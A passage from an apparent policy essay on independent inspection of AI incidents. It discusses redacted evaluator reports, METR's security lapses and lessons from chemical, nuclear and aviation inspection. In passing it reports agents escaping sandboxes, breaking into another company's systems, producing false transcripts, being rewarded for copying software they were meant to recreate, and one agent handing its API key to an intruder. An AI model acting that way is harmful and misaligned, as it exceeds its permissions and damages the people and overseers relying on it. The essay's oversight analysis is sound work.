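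McCandlish's second reason is better than the usual appeal to trade secrecy, because a faster race would be bad for people outside Anthropic too. But a company could say the same about almost any detail of a successful method, and outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the detail. The reason also applies only to publication, not to letting officials read the report in private, as Liam Byrne has argued on behalf of his parliamentary committee. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

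The roadmap argument is weaker for incidents. An explanation of what made a model reckless mostly helps other developers avoid the same mistake, and Anthropic has already published that it left certain training tasks out of Mythos 5. But training that makes an agent persist with a hard problem, for example, may make it both more useful and more likely to break out of its sandbox. A full account of that failure would partly explain how to build a more useful agent.

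### What a redaction statement tells a reader

METR opens its reports with a statement about what the company removed. In the Frontier Risk Report, it stated that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A reader who trusts METR to judge what is important can treat the published evidence as the basis for its conclusions. METR gave a similar assurance about its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. When a reader asked what was missing, METR's Lucas Sato listed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and background on an interim report, none of which had affected the conclusions.

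An evaluator can also judge the company's reasons for redacting material. In its review of an Anthropic sabotage report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed the next such report and drew on five passages missing from the public version. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relayed Anthropic's reason in November without endorsing it.

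A reader can infer from the November statement that Anthropic did not suppress the main conclusions and that these depend partly on unpublished evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot infer which way the missing evidence points. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even after seeing it, METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 plausible, which is hardly narrower than the range from the public benchmark analysis.

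An evaluator who has read a private document can tell the public whether the published version is faithful to it, usually without giving away secrets. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Inspectors could check a developer's account of an incident in the same way, and the developer would find it hard to argue that a sentence such as "the internal report describes an earlier warning" would help its competitors.

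### The security risk that evaluators add

Developers also worry that someone could steal their secrets from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own that make this a reasonable concern.

In March a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. An app on the server, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check, which left it open to the internet for several days. An intruder got one agent's API key, the credential that lets a program use a model, by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and the key had no spending limit.

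In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Over the same period, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that exposed unpublished data, including some output from confidential models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

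METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. In March its internal barriers kept the researcher from accessing anything secret. Those barriers failed in May because confidential data was in the wrong place, and METR was fortunate that an honest outsider found it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts.

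These barriers are part of a policy that METR described in February, before both incidents. The policy sorts information into six levels. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know which model they mean. Only the people working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. METR puts details of training and of internal incidents in its most sensitive category of company data, so almost all the material in an incident investigation would need the strictest protection.

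The rules also limit what the public can learn. METR's staff may comment on developers only from public information and should avoid sweeping comparisons outside official reports. If something is redacted from the official report, the public will therefore find it hard to learn elsewhere.

A small nonprofit would probably struggle to keep out a determined government's hackers. But developers have lapses too, and in July OpenAI's own agents may have exposed some of its internal systems to the internet. The relevant risk is the one evaluators add to the developer's own, and having them read material on the developer's premises keeps it small. METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's logs only in OpenAI's offices, so someone who broke into METR's computers would not have found the full transcripts. METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's laptops. The main remaining risk is that a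 person remembers something and repeats it.

### Inspectors who see secrets in other fields

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under what the treaty calls managed access, the inspected country can protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking for particular listed substances, so inspectors learn nothing about a company's other products. If it refuses to show something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. No country had demanded such an inspection by 2025, but inspectors have worked under similar protections in thousands of routine visits to chemical plants.

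Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can return to read them. At plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, inspectors enter the halls at short notice and follow agreed routes. They can see whether someone has rearranged the pipework to make weapons-grade uranium, but they do not see inside the centrifuges.

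Air accident investigators can examine a design in more detail. The NTSB can demand a manufacturer's proprietary data, and federal law restricts what it may publish. It can still publish a trade secret if safety requires, after hearing the company's objections. It withholds cockpit sound recordings but releases a transcript of the relevant parts. The important difference from METR's work at Anthropic in November is that a public body, rather than the company, makes the final decision about publication.

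These cases support Heidy Khlaaf's argument that AI companies could admit outsiders as the nuclear and aircraft industries do. Trade secrets have not kept inspectors out of those industries. In the New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, Khlaaf also criticised AI companies for often ignoring established safety and security practices from other industries.

The methods are harder to apply to AI than the principle. A chemical inspector can answer the main question without learning how a factory makes its products, and a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how a centrifuge works. With an AI model, the cause of a failure may itself be the secret, and covering the equipment would then hide the answer too. Aircraft investigators also face this problem, but a rival that learns one of Boeing's secrets needs factories, suppliers and years of certification to profit from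 it, while an AI developer could test a training method within days, working only from someone's memory of it.

On the other hand, AI secrets lose their value quickly. A method that gives one company an advantage this winter may be common knowledge a year later, whereas an aircraft design can stay valuable for decades. Developers could agree to restore redacted evidence after a fixed period, unless they could show a continuing danger. In November, METR could have asked Anthropic to set a date for this. A date would not have helped readers judge the risk at the time, but it would have let them check METR's judgement later, and both METR and Anthropic would have known that someone would check it.

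### A foreign inspector at an American developer

If OpenAI's agents broke into a European company and a European inspector wanted to read the transcripts in San Francisco, American export controls could be an obstacle even if OpenAI consented. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if the person never leaves California (US permanent residents are exempt). Letting someone read the material on a screen can count as a release. On-premises review stops an inspector from taking files away, but it does not solve this legal problem.

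Much of the evidence might not be subject to these controls. The rules on hacking tools, for example, exempt some information that people share to respond to a cyber incident. But that exemption is for people repairing the damage, and an inspector who arrives a month later may not qualify. The Commerce Department also showed in June that it can put new controls on models within days. If named inspectors had a licence agreed in advance, nobody would have to settle these questions while the evidence was getting old.

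Classified work is harder to show to outside inspectors. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company won contracts with the US Defense Department in 2025. The United States has agreements with Britain and the EU on protecting classified information, so a European official with a security clearance could in principle read some of it, but the American agency that owns the information would still have to agree to release it. Nothing public suggests that the incidents of 2026 took place on classified systems, so excluding those systems would have kept little from inspectors this year. However, officials might classify an embarrassing incident to keep inspectors away. An inspection agreement could let an American judge with a security clearance check whether the secrecy was justified.

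American law on chemical weapons inspections suggests what Congress would accept. It lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also insisted that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there. A similar rule for transcripts would be inconvenient but workable, because a second team could travel to the United States to read them. Letting the President refuse inspections would be much more damaging, since the best reason for having foreign inspectors is that the home government may want to protect its companies.

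The American government would have some reason to be cautious. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and the US can expect other countries to try something similar. Countries can reject individual chemical and nuclear inspectors, and a developer's home government would surely want the same right. Security clearances would help against spies but do less to stop inspectors from taking jobs at rival developers, so inspectors would also need to agree to a waiting period before taking such jobs.

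The inspectors could write a report in two parts. The public part would describe what happened, who knew about it and, in general terms, the cause. It would also list what was missing and why. The confidential part would contain the training details, the longer quotations and any unfixed software flaws. Participating governments could read it at the developer's offices or in a secure room at an embassy. If the company objected to a sentence in the public part, the best practice to copy would be the NTSB's, in which the company makes its case and a public body decides. The US government probably would not let a European body rule on an American company's secrets. A panel with members from both sides might be acceptable, provided that a general description was published if the panel deadlocked.

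### What could go ahead under these limits

| Part of an investigation | Could a foreign inspector do it? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing what the agents did | Yes | Software flaws stay secret until someone fixes them |
| Checking that the transcripts are complete | Yes | The inspector must choose the samples |
| Finding out what staff knew and decided | Yes | Staff may want lawyers present |
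| Reading the agents' reasoning | Mostly | Reading on the premises, with few quotations in public |
| Replaying the incident | Yes, through the company's staff | The company runs the model and the inspector sets the tests |
| Searching the training data | Partly | The company runs the searches and masks the examples |
| Retraining the model without suspect data | Only with the company's help | High cost, and the method stays confidential |
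| Comparing training methods across developers | Probably not | One team would hold several rivals' secrets |

Under these limits, foreign inspectors could do almost all of the work that METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. They could have discovered the false transcripts, as long as they had the same freedom to sample the message board.

Information about what staff knew and decided reveals few technical secrets. An inspector can ask who read the alert on 27 June, and why the company resumed tests on 7 July, without learning how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI nevertheless kept its safeguards and its response out of the outside investigation. Protecting trade secrets does not justify that exclusion, though OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as legal liability.

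Replays could work much like a supervised laboratory test. The inspector would write the changes to the transcript, the company's staff would run the model, and the inspector would see every result without handling the model. The company could cheat by running a different version of the model. To make this harder, the company could record a digital fingerprint of the model file soon after the incident, and the inspector could check the file against that fingerprint before each test.

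Searches of training data depend more on trust. An inspector could ask how often the company had rewarded an agent for getting round a restriction and receive only a count and some masked examples. To check that the company had searched properly, the inspector could include a question with a known answer. For instance, OpenAI has published a case in which an agent got a high score for copying software it was supposed to recreate, so a proper search should find it.

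The limits would hinder an investigation most when it reached the root cause. The company could retrain a model without the suspect tasks, and the inspector could report that the attacks became less frequent, but other scientists could not repeat the experiment without the confidential details. Comparing developers' training methods would be harder still. The UK AI Security Institute was able to compare models from two rival companies only because it studied the models' behavior, not their training.
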